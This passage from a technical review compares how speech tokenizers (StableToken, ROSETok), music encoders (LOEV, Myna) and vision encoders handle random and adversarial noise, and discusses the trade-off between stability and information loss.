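The error rate per bit falls to about 0.008%, and the share of changed tokens falls to about 0.1%.

Voting on bits also works better than voting on whole tokens. At one position in a noisy recording, three of the five voters produced the wrong token. Two had the same bit wrong and the third had a different bit wrong, so the majority was still correct for every bit and the final token was right.

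During training, two randomly chosen voters receive a noisy version of the recording while the other three receive the clean one. The consensus loss penalises disagreement:

L = (1/5) Σ ‖pᵢ − p̄‖²,

where pᵢ is the list of 13 numbers from voter i before rounding and p̄ is the average over all five. Because most voters hear the clean version, the average stays close to the clean result, and the noisy voters learn to match it. The loss uses the numbers before rounding because they provide a smoother training signal than the bits.

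Averaged over six kinds of noise, StableToken's unit edit distance was 10.17%, compared with 26.17% for the steadier S3 tokenizer. The 10.17% isn't directly comparable with the 0.1% in the example, which assumes a particular bit error rate and counts changed tokens. But real voters would be expected to do worse than independent ones because they all receive the output of the same encoder, so noise that moves that output can push several voters over a boundary together.

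Song and colleagues also trained versions that isolate the effect of voting. Without noise in training, the distance under Gaussian noise was 34.53% with one voter and 30.77% with five. If we treat these distances as shares of changed tokens, five voters with independent errors would have had a distance of about 0.4%. In a separate set of shorter training runs, going from five voters to seven reduced the distance only from 18.68% to 18.10%.

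Most of the improvement therefore came from training on noise with the consensus loss, which reduced the distance to 12.93%. The training and test sets used the same kinds of noise, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because everyday sounds from categories not in the training data gave a distance of 10.96%, almost the same as the 10.65% for familiar ones.

Stable tokens also seem to help the systems that use them. Song and colleagues trained the same language model to transcribe speech from the tokens of several tokenizers. The results were similar for clean speech, but on real recordings from noisy places, the word error rate was 35.90% with StableToken and 51.08% with GLM-4-Voice, the next best tokenizer. The tokenizers also differ in their training data, so stability may not explain the whole gap.

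### Resistance to random noise and to optimised noise

StableToken held up poorly against the optimised noise that Zhang and colleagues developed. They tested StableToken and their own tokenizer, ROSETok, by training a small language model on clean recordings to identify the intent of spoken commands. The model received each tokenizer's continuous representation, before rounding. The table gives the model's scores out of 100.

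| Tokenizer | Clean speech | Gaussian noise | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, first stage | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, second stage | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

Rounding and voting did not rescue StableToken, which scored 27.9 under optimised noise when the model received its representation after quantisation.

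In the first stage of training, ROSETok receives speech with Gaussian noise and learns both to reconstruct the clean recording and to match Whisper's representation of it. The second stage repeats this with 2,000 recordings that contain optimised noise.

Zhang and colleagues computed the noise from other encoders, not from ROSETok, and the second training stage used the same attack as the test. The score of 77.9 shows that ROSETok can learn to resist this type of noise, but noise computed from ROSETok itself could do far more damage. The comparison may also be unfair to StableToken, because its encoder started from the weights of Whisper, one of the encoders that the noise was meant to disrupt.

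A smaller experiment tested what each part of the training contributes. Without noisy inputs in training, the score on a command-recognition test was 69.3 for clean speech and 11.4 for noisy speech. Adding noisy inputs made the representation much more stable, raising the score for noisy speech to 60.0, but lowered the score for clean speech to 61.1. When Zhang and colleagues instead removed the comparison with Whisper, the scores fell to 7.1 for clean speech and 5.2 for noisy speech, even though ROSETok reconstructed the sound about as well as before.

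### Music encoders that ignore pitch or tempo

Developers often train music encoders, such as CLMR, to match altered copies of the same excerpt. If the alterations include pitch shifts, the encoder learns to ignore pitch.

In *Leave-One-EquiVariant*, Guinot, Quinton and Fazekas (2024) measured what such an encoder loses. They trained the same architecture with different sets of alterations, froze each resulting encoder, and trained small heads on it for several tasks. Pitch shifts went up to four semitones in either direction, and tempo ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times the original. All scores are out of 100, and the key recognition score gives partial credit for closely related keys.

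| Alterations in training | Tagging | Key | Tempo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pitch nor tempo | 89.7 | 57.4 | 70.4 |
| Pitch | 90.1 | 16.7 | 72.1 |
| Tempo | 90.3 | 64.7 | 36.0 |
| Both | 90.6 | 15.9 | 65.1 |
| Both, with LOEV | 90.5 | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Both, with LOEV++ | 90.6 | 44.2 | 72.6 |

Learning to ignore pitch slightly improved tagging but removed most of the information about musical key. Training with tempo changes did similar damage to tempo estimation. The damage was smaller when training included both pitch and tempo changes, and Guinot and colleagues could not fully explain why.

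LOEV gives the encoder extra heads during training. One head learns to ignore every alteration except pitch shifts, because its loss treats two copies of an excerpt as a match only if neither has a pitch shift. Another head does the same for tempo changes. All the heads use the encoder's output, so the encoder can't discard information about pitch or tempo.

LOEV++ also gives each head its own section of the embedding, so a developer could use only the section that suits a task. But the separation is far from complete. The section trained to ignore all alterations still scored 39.0 for key, close to the 43.0 for the section meant to keep pitch.

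A simpler solution is to avoid alterations that destroy useful information. Myna, another music encoder, learns by matching copies of an excerpt, each missing random parts of its spectrogram. The version for recognising keys divides the spectrogram into narrow vertical strips, each containing all the frequencies at one moment. In *Masked Contrastive Pre-Training Improves Music Audio Key Detection*, Yonay, Hammond and Yang (2026) found that a single linear layer on its frozen embeddings scored 73.0 for identifying the key of electronic dance music. A larger head scored 75.9, slightly more than the best earlier system. These scores aren't comparable with those for LOEV, because the two studies split the data differently.

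Yonay and colleagues also report that a linear function can usually predict how an alteration will move Myna's embedding. A head could learn to compensate for such a movement, so the embedding wouldn't have to stay the same when the input is altered. Deng and colleagues found no small set of directions shared by all songs, which is consistent with the Myna result because a linear function can move different songs in different directions.

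### Whether stability has to cost information

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues argue that forcing a model to ignore small changes can make it ignore meaningful ones. Suppose a few faint strokes turn a handwritten 3 into what people read as an 8, and the total change is within the limit used in training. A classifier that never changes its answer within that limit must be wrong about one of the two images. When the researchers altered handwritten digits in this way, people gave the altered digits new labels, but provably robust classifiers kept the old ones.

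A similar problem arises for an encoder that ignores small changes. If its embedding stayed the same after any pitch shift of 25 cents, it would also stay the same after four such shifts, which make a semitone, and after 48, which make an octave. The embedding would then contain no information about pitch. A stable encoder should therefore respond to small changes, but only in proportion to their size.

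A tokenizer's output can't change gradually, because each token either changes or stays the same. If we gradually turn one recording into another with different tokens, there must be a point where an arbitrarily small step changes a token. Training can move these points away from ordinary speech, but it can't remove them.

Tramèr and colleagues' argument is less of a problem for truly imperceptible changes, because a change that nobody can see can't turn a 3 into an 8 for human readers. The problem arises because limits on pixel values also permit some visible, meaningful changes, especially in simple images such as digits. A limit of 4 levels on photographs should rarely permit such changes, so this argument probably doesn't explain why FARE's clean caption score in LLaVA fell from 115.5 to 102.4.

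Ilyas and colleagues' account is a better explanation, since a robust encoder may have to ignore faint patterns that do help to identify objects. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, FARE's clean accuracy fell from 84.8% to 47.0% on photographs of different dishes, but only from 97.5% to 92.0% on a dataset with ten broad classes. Telling similar dishes apart may depend more on fine texture. However, FARE's extra training used only ImageNet, so the encoder may instead have become worse at whatever ImageNet covers poorly.

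At least part of the loss in clean performance is avoidable. At the same limit of 4 levels, FARE scored 14 points higher than TeCoA on clean captions and was also more robust. Adding noise to StableToken's training slightly reduced word errors on clean speech, and adversarial training improved the birdsong classifiers of Heinrich and colleagues. The genre classifiers of Kereliuk and colleagues lost accuracy but gained almost no protection, so a drop in clean performance doesn't show that a repair has worked.

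Some tasks depend on imperceptible information. For example, a detector for inaudible watermarks would be useless with an encoder that ignored every inaudible change, though a speech recogniser using the same encoder would probably benefit.
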